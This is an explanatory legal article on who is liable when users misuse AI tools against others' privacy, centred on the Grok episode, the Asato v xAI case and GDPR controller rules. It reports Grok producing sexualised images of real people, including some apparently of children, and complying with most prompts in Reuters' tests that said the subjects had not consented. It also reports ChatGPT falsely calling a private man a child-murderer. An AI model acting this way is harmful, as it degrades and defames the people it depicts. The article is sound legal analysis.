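# Liability of AI developers and distributors when users violate other people's privacy

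## The people in the chain and the Grok episode

The law on AI developers' and distributors' liability for users' privacy violations determines when a company is responsible for what someone else did with its tool. For example, a user might ask an image generator to undress a classmate. The classmate, who never dealt with the company, wants the picture removed and perhaps compensation. The user is the obvious wrongdoer, but users are often anonymous, abroad or without money, so victims tend to pursue the company that trained the model or the one that made it available. No single statute governs these claims. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, they rest on data protection law, privacy torts, product liability and, increasingly, statutes written specifically for AI tools.

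Users violate other people's privacy with AI in five main ways. In the best known, a user uploads an ordinary photograph, and a nudification tool (or a general image model with weak filters) returns a fabricated image of the same person naked or in a sexual pose. Voice cloning models need only a short recording to read out any text in the speaker's voice. Chatbots also produce false statements about named people, which users then pass on as fact. The other two ways don't involve fabrication. Face search tools turn a photograph into a numerical template and compare it with templates of pictures from the web, so that a user can identify a stranger in the street. AI recorders, in meeting software or in a pair of glasses, capture and transcribe people who don't know that anyone is recording.

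### Roles in the chain

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, illustrates every role in the chain. A developer trains an AI model or substantially modifies it, and a provider puts an AI system on the market or runs it as a service under its own name. xAI is both, since it trains and maintains Grok's model and offers it through an app and the website grok.com, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses someone else's AI system in its own activity. The social network X is a deployer. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reports that X has built Grok into its service in various ways since 2024, for instance to add context to users' posts. A distributor makes a model or tool available without having built it, as Apple and Google do by carrying the Grok app in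 their app stores. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that both stores kept the app in January 2026, although they had removed similar "nudifying" apps from other developers.

The user and the affected person are at the far end of the chain. The user's request produces the violation, and the affected person is anyone whom the output depicts, describes or identifies, or whom the tool records. Three teenagers in Tennessee, for example, are suing over Grok. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that abusers allegedly took one plaintiff's yearbook and homecoming photos and made sexual material from them. Here the abusers are the users and the teenager is the affected person, who, like most affected people, had no say in what anyone else in the chain did.

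On X, people usually call on Grok in replies to someone else's post. The nonprofit AI Forensics found that 95.3 percent of the messages calling on Grok were replies, and that in 97.5 percent of those replies the user had not written the original post. These figures are only a rough guide to how often users asked Grok to undress someone else, because they cover requests of every kind (at least a quarter asked for an image) and the author of a post is not always the person in the picture.

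A company's role depends on what it does, so one company can have several roles. Google, for example, develops and provides its own chatbot, Gemini, and distributes Grok through its app store.

### How Grok is joined to X

The overlap goes further with Grok because the chatbot and the network are connected in both directions. An X user can tag @grok in a reply to anyone's post and ask for an altered version of the picture, and the account posts the result publicly. X also puts an "Edit image with Grok" option on any image a user comes across. This option opens Grok's app or website, where a "Share on X" button lets the user post the result to X.

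Grok and X are run by legally separate companies. X.AI LLC provides Grok, X Internet Unlimited Company in Dublin (XIUC) runs X in the European Economic Area and the UK, and X Corp. runs it elsewhere. But xAI owns X (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). One business therefore trained the model, ran the service and owned the network on which the pictures spread, making it developer, provider and distributor at once. A court, however, gives judgment against particular companies, so it must say what each of them did.

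Regulators also have to decide whether Grok counts as part of X. Very large platforms in the EU must report every year on the risks their services create. X's three reports so far never mention Grok, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X had to assess it in both cases. Given the buttons just described, it is hard to see how Grok could be neither.

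The company has changed its name more than once, and "xAI" below refers to it under all of its names. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the unit became SpaceXAI on 6 July (Gizmodo, 2026). On 4 October, Musk agreed to rename it SpaceXSI after President Trump had pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI*, 2026). When Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok on 23 November, a SpaceXSI spokesperson responded for the company. The Oregon complaint named SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC among the defendants, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026).

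### The episode

On or around 29 December 2025 Musk announced that X users could edit images on the platform with Grok. The chatbot could already produce sexual content, and had had a "Spicy Mode" since August, but now anyone could use it to sexualize a stranger's photo, in public and in seconds. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's X account between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many of the requests were to undress women in photos, and some were to undress children.

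X blamed the users, and TechSpot quotes a spokesperson as saying that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." Around 9 January X restricted the image feature to paying customers (Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January). The paywall sharply reduced the number of images but did not stop Grok from undressing people in them. According to Futurism's timeline, the web version of Grok also went on producing such images for free.

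On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the @grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The measures did not cover Grok's own app and website. On 16 January the Guardian reported that it had turned photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the result on X without any sign of moderation. The Amsterdam District Court quotes this article.

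The account of the next restrictions comes from the companies themselves. Their lawyers wrote in March that since at least 20 January, safeguards on both X and grok.com had restricted users' ability worldwide to make Grok show real people in revealing clothing. The Amsterdam court ordered the companies on 26 March to stop making and offering such images. It doubted that the safeguards worked and found it unclear why they seemed to leave out the standalone app.

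Reuters had by then run its own tests, though it did not publish the results until 3 February. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* gives the details. Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the subject had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they meant to use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

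Reuters could not tell whether the drop from 82 to 67 percent came from a change in the system or from chance. The second round took place a week after the supposed worldwide safeguards, so its results are hard to reconcile with the companies' account unless the reporters were using the standalone app. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test does not show how Grok would have handled those requests. They also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time, so refusal was evidently possible with the technology of the day.

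### How many images

The most quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and that 23,338 of them appeared to show children. CCDH used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made on X in that time. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces a table that lists 12,995 images in the sample (65 percent) as sexualised and 101 as likely to show children. CCDH scaled both counts up to the full 4.6 million.

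With a sample that large, chance hardly affects the estimate of 3 million. It matters more for the estimate of images of children, which is based on a count of 101. That count could easily have been 20 higher or lower, which would put the estimate anywhere from about 19,000 to about 28,000, before allowing for mistakes by the sorting tool. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which treats the middle of that range as the minimum and assumes that every image meets a legal definition that CCDH did not apply.

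The larger problem is that CCDH's category includes any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. As Engadget points out, CCDH did not look at the prompts, so an invented woman in a bikini, made from text alone, counts the same as a classmate whom someone digitally undressed. Musk's picture of himself would also count. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised output, and nobody has published a reliable number for the real people who appear in those images without their consent.

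Conger and colleagues used a different method and got a lower figure. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. This count does not measure consent either. But Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on X, so it helps that a newspaper with its own data and method also estimated a number in the millions.

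X also hosted the images. CCDH found that about 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that anyone with the direct link could still open images from deleted posts.

### Own wrongs, other people's wrongs and duties to regulators

Suppose a user replies to a woman's holiday photo with a request to undress her, and @grok posts the result. She may claim that xAI itself wronged her, because its computers processed her photo and its chatbot's account published the result. This claim does not depend on the user's guilt. Or she may claim that the user wronged her and xAI helped. In English and American law, supplying the means is not enough for this second claim. The helper must, in general, have known of the wrong or shared in the plan for it. A company's lawyers will prefer to treat the case as one about helping the user, because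 it is hard to prove that the company knew of one request among millions.

Companies also owe separate duties to regulators. A company can breach these before any harm occurs, for example by skipping a risk assessment. The usual result is a fine or an order, which pays the woman nothing. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into such duties on 26 January, covering whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform.

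Such duties may overlap little with liability, as British regulators' actions in February showed. The media regulator, Ofcom (2026), which had been investigating X since 12 January, explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot's images only if users can share them with one another through the service, if they come from a web search, or if they are pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. The same day, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), opened investigations into XIUC and X.AI over similar images. Neither regulator's action decided whether a woman in one of the pictures could sue. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom's case moved in October to the stage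 at which it decides whether X met its duties. The Commission's case was still open in early December.

### Four bodies of law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The UK has its own version. A photograph of a recognisable face is personal data, and storing it, altering it or doing almost anything else with it counts as processing. Most duties fall on the controller, who decides why and how to process the data, alone or jointly with others. A processor, such as a cloud company storing a client's files, acts on a controller's behalf and instructions and has fewer duties. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how the Grok affair led European authorities to treat the images as possibly unlawful processing, rather than only as offensive content for X to moderate.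 The inquiry into XIUC that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced on 17 February covers the GDPR's general principles, the need for a legal basis, data protection by design and the duty to assess impact in advance. Whether or not a regulator acts, an affected person can claim compensation under the GDPR, including for non-material damage such as distress.

Privacy torts, which are civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue, focus on the conduct of a particular wrongdoer. Most American states recognise some or all of four: intruding on someone's private affairs, publicising private facts, placing a person in a false light, and appropriating a name or likeness. English courts rely mainly on one, misuse of private information. Judges developed these rules for people who pry or publish, so the natural defendant is the user. To hold the company liable, the affected person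 has to show that it published the material or exploited the likeness itself, or that it assisted the user. It is easier to argue that the company itself published or exploited a picture that @grok posted in public than one that a user downloaded from a private chat.

A product liability claim avoids the question of who invaded whose privacy. The claimant argues that the product was defective, say because it lacked filters that competing products had, and that the defect caused the injury. The refusals by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama are useful evidence for such a claim. But American courts still disagree on whether an online service is a product. A new EU directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates psychological harm only if that harm is medically recognised. Much of what people suffer from a fake nude is humiliation that does not amount to a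 diagnosable condition.

Host immunity is a defence, so a claimant still needs some other law to sue under. Under the EU's hosting exemption, a host is not liable for users' illegal content until it knows of it. In the US, Section 230 goes further and shields online services from liability for information provided by someone else, in most cases even after they learn of it. Both rules cover only content that came from another person. If a user uploads a fake made with some other tool, X is plainly a host. If the user contributes one sentence and a stranger's photo, and Grok makes the picture, it is much less clear whether X is a host. xAI continues to hold users responsible. In its statement on the Oregon and Virginia suits, which Silverman quotes, it says that the people who tried to generate the material did so "by deliberately violating our Terms of Service". That may well be true of the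 users, but it doesn't settle who provided the image.

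## Whether fabricated material can violate privacy

When a user makes a fake nude of a real woman with an image generator, the body shown isn't hers. The model generates it without a nude photo of her, so the picture reveals no secret about her. A developer can therefore argue that the picture doesn't violate her privacy, even if it is cruel and perhaps criminal for the user to make. If that is right, she has no privacy claim against anyone, including whoever made or hosted the picture.

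The argument that fabricated material can violate privacy has three premises: the picture relates to an identifiable person, false information about someone is still information about them, and privacy law protects more than secrets. The first is rarely disputed, because people usually make deepfakes of someone viewers will recognise. The second is harder to apply to material that viewers know is fictional than to false claims presented as true. If a newspaper invents a politician's affair, it tells readers something about the politician, and some will believe it. It is less clear that a picture conveys information about the person it depicts if every viewer knows it is fabricated.

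### Fabricated output as personal data

Data protection law gives the clearest answer. Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, and the information need not be true or secret. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam candidate who wanted to see his marked script, the EU's Court of Justice held that even opinions count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. A fake nude of an identifiable woman is linked to her in all three ways, because it depicts her, the user made it to portray her, and it affects how other people treat her.

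The GDPR's accuracy principle also implies that false information can be personal data. Article 5(1)(d) requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay, and there would be nothing to correct if only true information counted. In *Generative AI and data protection*, Ruschemeier (2025) applies the same reasoning to chatbots and argues that a model that produces the names and biographical details of real people is processing personal data, whether or not the details are correct. A model can also invent a story using a name that happens to belong to someone, in which case readers, rather than the model, connect the story to that person.

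The argument is simpler for images. A tool that digitally undresses someone must first process a real photograph of her, and that photograph is personal data whether or not the fabricated image is. It doesn't help the company much that she posted the photograph herself, because the GDPR also covers public data and posting a photograph doesn't mean consenting to this use of it.

Article 9 forbids the processing of especially sensitive data, including data "concerning a natural person's sex life", unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It is unclear whether a fake nude concerns the sex life of someone who never did what it shows. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. But that case was about what a company might infer, rightly or wrongly, from people's browsing,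 which is quite different from a picture that everyone knows is fake. A fake video of a sexual act also fits the wording much better than a fake picture of someone in a bikini. British courts may take account of the judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

The accuracy principle is awkward to use against deepfakes because the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 defines "inaccurate" as incorrect or misleading as to a matter of fact, and a company can argue that an obvious fake misleads nobody. The affected person is better off relying on the requirements that processing be lawful and fair, which don't depend on whether anyone was fooled.

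### False private information in English law

In a claim for misuse of private information, English courts first ask whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. If she did, they then ask whether her right to a private life outweighs the other side's freedom of expression. The test goes back to *Campbell v MGN* (2004), in which the model Naomi Campbell sued the Daily Mirror over details and photographs of her treatment for drug addiction. In *Murray v Express Newspapers* (2008), about a photograph of J.K. Rowling's small son in the street, the Court of Appeal listed factors that matter for the first question, including what the claimant was doing and where, the nature and purpose of the intrusion, its effect on her, and whether she consented.

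Falsity is not a defence to a privacy claim. The leading authority is *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), in which the folk singer Loreena McKennitt sued a former friend who had written a book about her. The friend argued that McKennitt could not claim privacy over passages she said were untrue. The Court of Appeal rejected this, and Lord Justice Longmore wrote that the question is whether the information is private, not whether it is true or false. Otherwise, claimants would have to go through an intimate story line by line and confirm which parts were true to stop its publication.

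*P v Quigley* (2008) involved something closer to a deepfake. The High Court barred the defendant from carrying out his threat to publish a novella in which thinly disguised versions of the claimants took part in invented sexual acts. However, readers who recognise the people in such a novella may suspect that some of it is true. Neither case decides whether someone can expect privacy in a scene that no sensible viewer would think was real.

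English law also recognises no general right to control one's own image, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Fenty v Arcadia* (2015). Rihanna won that case, over a Topshop T-shirt with her photograph on it, only because buyers might think she had endorsed it. But judges have long treated photographs as doing more than conveying facts. In *Douglas v Hello!* (2005), about pictures taken secretly at a film stars' wedding, the Court of Appeal observed that a photograph makes the viewer a spectator and sometimes a voyeur. Someone looking at a convincing fake nude is in much the same position, even if he knows it is fake.

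The law firm Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* (2026) points out that nobody had yet tested these rules on the output of generative AI in an English court. A claim against xAI may now test them.

### Asato v xAI

Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, condemned the Grok pictures on 6 January 2026, calling the use of AI to strip women a form of sexual assault. From around 11 January, users began asking Grok for similar pictures of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) describes her court filing. One video, made from a television interview she had given, shows a group of men assaulting her. She alleges that Grok added details no user had requested, such as her clothes being pulled up. Other pictures show her in a bikini or, according to Tomlinson's *Labour MP launches legal against against Elon Musk's AI firm* (2026), pregnant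 in a kitchen. Stanciuc's *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (2026) reports that users then reshared the material on X and used it to generate more.

Asato sued X.AI LLC in the High Court on 3 June and set out her case in full in late July. She claims misuse of private information and breaches of five articles of the UK GDPR: the general principles (Article 5), the need for a legal basis (Article 6), the protection of sensitive data (Article 9), the right to object (Article 21) and data protection by design (Article 25). She says xAI is responsible, as controller, for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images it published.

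Much of Asato's case is about the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. She alleges that xAI told Grok that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and that it should "assume good intent". According to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, the instructions she cites also included one to refuse help with criminal activity. She also alleges that xAI had weakened earlier filters.

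She wants a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR, and damages, including aggravated damages, which English courts award when a defendant's conduct has made the injury worse. She has also asked for a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The order would require xAI to delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" to prevent Grok from generating images of her or training on her data.

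Lucie Audibert, one of Jess Asato's solicitors, says in Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case* (2026) that the arguments in the case will probably be about whether a deepfake is an image of the victim "in which she has an expectation of privacy". Audibert thinks it is, at least when someone makes the image look exactly like the victim and means it to degrade or harm her.

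xAI's written defence, dated 29 October, denies liability on both grounds. According to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including a video of Asato being chloroformed. It left others up, and argues that reasonable viewers would understand them "to be AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so that she has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it says among other things that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It also denies that she is entitled to the compliance order.

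The privacy argument is serious because it relies on a point that *McKennitt* left open. But it treats whether a picture looks real and whether viewers believe the event took place as the same question. A photorealistic picture of an MP in a bikini may fool nobody who sees it under a user's request to Grok, but it may fool quite a few people once it is downloaded and sent round her constituency without the request. The lack of consent and the purpose of degrading her, which are both on the *Murray* list, also count in Asato's favour even if every viewer knows that the picture is fake. The argument fits the bikini pictures much better than the videos, which may be why the company stresses that it took the worst video down.

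The two sides may not be talking about the same pictures. When Asato filed her claim in June, Ravi Naik, another of her lawyers, said that his firm had already secured the removal of the offending images (Computer Weekly, *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). Yet the defence refers to images that the company allowed to remain. Either more had turned up by October or the law firm had not asked for all of them to be removed.

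The point about prompts concerns who decided on the processing, and so who the controller is, not whether the images are personal data. Asato attacked it in a press statement on 19 November. By her account, the company admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests with "its own graphic details", gathered pictures from all over the web and posted Grok's output through its own account. "Yet it also claims it is a neutral bystander," she said. This is an opponent's paraphrase of a legal document, but if it is right about the rewriting, users didn't fully determine the final prompts.

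No judge had ruled on any of this by early December. A court that found a breach of data protection law might have little need to decide the hard question of whether an obvious fake is private information.

### The American privacy torts

American law covers privacy violations under several torts, none of which fits fabricated images well. Most states follow the definitions in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law.

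A claim for publicising private facts would fail here because the facts must be true. Intrusion requires someone to pry into another person's private space or affairs in a highly offensive way, for instance with a hidden camera, and a user who alters a public photograph hasn't seen anything private. A false light claim looks more promising. It covers publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone, if the person responsible knew that the impression was false or recklessly ignored the risk. But the publicity must reach the public at large or something close to it, and a picture that no reasonable viewer believes arguably gives no false impression. This obvious-fiction defence is stronger against a false light claim than it is in England.

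Several states, including New York and Texas, reject false light altogether. xAI and Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, have sued each other in those two states over Grok's pictures of her. *Defective by Design* (Baldocchi, 2026) explains that St. Clair's more novel claim is that Grok is a defective product.

Appropriation, the use of someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit, doesn't depend on deception. An advertiser who puts a stranger's face on a poster is liable even if no one thinks she endorsed the product. The benefit requirement is harder to meet. Some states require a commercial use, and a user who makes a fake picture to humiliate a classmate isn't selling anything. xAI does sell subscriptions to a service that makes such pictures, but a court would have to accept that it profits from the victim's likeness in particular and not just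 from image editing. Baldocchi cites a 2019 article by Douglas Harris, who argued that several tort doctrines could not deal with published deepfakes of people who aren't celebrities. The elements of these torts are still much the same.

Defamation law protects reputation. The claimant must show that the defendant published a statement about her that lowers her in other people's eyes, and truth is a complete defence. Truth is no defence to a claim about private facts or misuse of private information, and the claimant needn't show that anyone thinks less of her. Someone who passes off a fake nude as a real photograph may well defame the woman in it, since the image falsely implies that she posed. Labelling it as fake removes that implication but not the humiliation, which is why affected people turn to privacy law.

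### A realistic nude and an evident caricature

The strongest case for treating fabricated material as a violation of privacy is a realistic nude. It is personal data, it intrudes on the part of life that English courts protect most closely, and it does harm even if nobody believes it is real. Parliament took a similar view when it made it an offence to create such images without consent. The offence, which has been in force since February 2026 and which Asato's claim invokes, covers pictures that only appear to be photographs, whether or not anyone thinks they are genuine. According to Offlimits, the organisation that brought the case, the Amsterdam court's order against Grok covers the digital undressing of anyone who lives in the Netherlands. A ban in those terms applies to unconvincing fakes as well as convincing ones.

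xAI's argument properly applies to caricature. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered a painting that showed public figures, including an Austrian politician, naked and engaged in sexual acts. The artist had stuck newspaper photographs of their faces onto crudely painted bodies. The Austrian courts had banned its exhibition at the politician's request. The European Court held that the ban violated freedom of expression, partly because the painting was obviously not meant to depict reality.

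The precedent is very helpful to xAI, because British courts must take Strasbourg judgments into account. But nobody could have mistaken the bodies in the painting for photographs, and the painter was making a work of art. A user who types "put her in a bikini" gets a photorealistic body and usually isn't commenting on anything. The picture of Asato pregnant in a kitchen is a harder case. It is sexist rather than sexual, its target is a politician, and someone could defend it as a crude joke about her views. She would probably lose a privacy claim if a cartoonist had drawn it.

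American law protects caricature even more strongly. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), Hustler had run a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. The Supreme Court held that a public figure cannot recover damages for emotional distress over a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly. Unlike Falwell, the teenagers suing over Grok are private individuals, and xAI would struggle to argue that the pictures of them are parody.

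Under the GDPR, an obvious caricature is still personal data about its target, but it can be justified on different grounds. The GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with journalism and artistic expression, and the UK exempts artistic work from many of the rules where publication is in the public interest. Such exemptions are a better way to protect satire than saying that obvious fictions aren't about anyone.

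### A cloned voice

A recognisable voice is personal data, and so is a recording in which a model imitates it. A cloned voice generally isn't sensitive data under Article 9. Voiceprints fall under that article only when someone uses them to identify a person uniquely, and a cloning tool copies the voice without trying to establish whose it is. The script can still make the recording sensitive data, for example if the voice appears to confess to an illness or an affair.

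What a voice clone is made to say also matters in English law. If a user makes a clone of a teacher's voice read out a weather forecast, it is hard to identify any private information the user has misused. If the user makes the clone confess to an affair, the case resembles *McKennitt*, and is in one respect worse for the user, because listeners have no visible oddities to warn them that the recording is fake. The defence that the material was obviously fiction will seldom be available for a good clone.

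In the US, appropriation claims work better for fake voices than for fake nudes, at least if the speaker is known and the use is commercial. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that Ford could be liable for hiring a singer to imitate Bette Midler in an advertisement. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors sued a company that allegedly sold AI clones of their voices, and a federal judge in New York let their claims under the state's privacy statute proceed. Both cases were about a defendant's use of voices in its own business. A fraudster who rings a pensioner in her grandson's voice also appropriates it for his own benefit, but the company whose tool he used is less directly involved. False light requires publicity, so a single phone call doesn't give the grandson that claim.

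### A chatbot's false accusation

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints about false statements by ChatGPT. It filed the first with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for noyb's founder, Max Schrems. Ruschemeier recounts that OpenAI neither corrected the error nor answered Schrems's request to know what data it was processing. OpenAI said it could block information about him but could not correct the date alone. Ruschemeier explains that a search engine can delete or correct a link, whereas a language model calculates a new text for each question, so correcting one answer doesn't fix the next.

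The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third, but it also included correct details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. Those details make it very hard to argue that the story was about an imaginary person with the same name.

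He was also the only known reader of the answer. That would seriously weaken a defamation claim, which requires publication to someone else, but under the GDPR it is enough that OpenAI processed false data about him. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for such questions and no longer called him a murderer. noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the system. Whether that argument succeeds depends partly on whether a model itself contains personal data.

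The Austrian complaint had meanwhile gone to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI now provides ChatGPT in Europe through an Irish company. The regulator said in March 2025 that it was still handling the case. Neither complaint had led to a decision by then.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and in the US this warning has helped it defeat a defamation claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed the claim, partly because the journalist had seen the warnings and did not believe the answer. European regulators give such warnings less weight. Their joint task force on ChatGPT wrote in 2024 that users are likely to take ChatGPT's output as factually accurate, including what it states about individuals, and that OpenAI must comply with the accuracy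 principle even if it warns them that the tool may be unreliable.

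## Who counts as the controller of what a user generates

A fake nude can be personal data about the woman it depicts, but she still has to work out whom to sue. In response to Jess Asato's claim, xAI pleads that it did not determine the content of users' prompts. In effect, it is arguing that the users, not xAI, were the controllers. If a court accepts this, Asato will have to look for the people who typed the prompts, and most of the duties she accuses xAI of breaching will not have applied to the company.

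### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

The GDPR assigns these roles by what a company does. Under Article 4(7), the controller is whoever determines "the purposes and means" of the processing, or why and how it is done. A shop that keeps its customers' addresses to send them catalogues is a controller. The printing firm that puts the addresses on the envelopes is a processor, because it uses them only on the shop's behalf. If the shop and a charity decide to build a mailing list together, they are joint controllers, and Article 26 requires them to agree on who will do what.

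The European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national data protection regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020) that a contract can help identify the controller but doesn't always settle the matter. A company described as a processor in a contract can still be a controller, even if it has no access to the data.

The EDPB lets processors decide practical matters that it calls non-essential means. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2020), a processor may choose the hardware, software or security measures. Only a controller may decide the essential means: which data to process, whose data to process, how long to process it and who has access to it. A processor that decides any of these becomes a controller for that processing.

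Image generators are hard to classify under this scheme. A provider could argue that its model is only the software the user edits with, and software is on the list of non-essential means. But a user who types "put her in a bikini" leaves almost everything about the resulting body to the model. The provider's choices in training and filtering therefore affect which data about the woman the picture will contain, and the choice of data is on the list of essential means.

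A company can also be a controller for some operations and a processor for others, because the roles apply to each operation separately. For example, when a user asks @grok to alter a stranger's photo, xAI's computers fetch the photo, generate a new picture, post it, store it and perhaps later use it for training.

A controller has broader duties and liability than a processor. It needs a legal basis for the processing, must respect the ban on using sensitive data, and must handle erasure requests. Article 25 also requires it to build data protection into the design of the processing. A processor mainly has to follow the controller's instructions and keep the data secure, and it owes compensation only if it breaches its own duties.

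### Private users

The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book or a family album. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reads this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had put details about her colleagues on a home page, including one colleague's foot injury. The court held that the exemption does not cover publishing information to an indefinite number of people. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court denied it to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street.

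A user who has @grok post a fake nude in a public reply is therefore not exempt. A user who makes one in a private app and keeps it on his phone may well be exempt, because the exemption depends on how private the activity is, not on how badly he behaves. Sending the picture to a class group chat falls in between. The number of recipients is limited, but it is hard to call an activity purely personal when it is aimed at humiliating someone in front of her classmates.

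A user's household exemption does not extend to the company behind the tool. According to recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the regulation still applies to controllers or processors "which provide the means" for household processing. The recital doesn't specify which of the two a given company is, so a provider could accept that the GDPR applies and still argue that it is only a processor for an exempt user. That would be the best outcome for the provider, because the user would have no duties as controller and the provider would have only a few as processor. But a court would have good reason to be sceptical, because the affected person would have almost no one to hold responsible under the GDPR. If the provider is instead a controller and the user is exempt, the provider alone bears all of a controller's duties.

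### From fan pages to classified advertisements

The CJEU has found companies to be joint controllers even when their influence over the processing was quite modest. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company had a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. The company argued that it had no say in what Facebook did with the data. The court held it jointly responsible because opening the page had given Facebook the opportunity to collect the data, and setting filters for the statistics had influenced the processing.

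In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had built Facebook's "Like" button into its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook as soon as the page loaded, even if they never clicked on it or had no Facebook account. The shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, since it used the button to promote its goods. It was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

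In both cases, the dispute was about whether the small business that used the tool was a controller. Nobody seriously doubted that Facebook, which had built the tool, was one. In claims over AI output, the dispute is usually about the company that built the tool. The two judgments help an affected person because they require only a little influence over the processing for someone to count as a controller. But *Fashion ID* also helps providers, who can argue that they aren't responsible for what a user does with a picture after downloading it.

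A later case, *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), made joint controllership easier to establish. It concerned a Covid app that a Lithuanian health authority had commissioned from a private company. The CJEU held that parties can be joint controllers without taking a decision together, as long as their separate decisions complement each other and have a tangible effect on the purposes and means of the processing. An AI provider and an anonymous user could meet that test even if they never discuss anything.

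### *Russmedia*

The most important case for AI providers concerns a false advertisement on the Romanian marketplace publi24.ro. An unknown person posted it on 1 August 2018. It presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her phone number and photographs of her, used without her consent. The site's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. A court in Cluj awarded her €7,000. A second court reversed this because it held that Russmedia was merely a host, and a third asked the CJEU for guidance.

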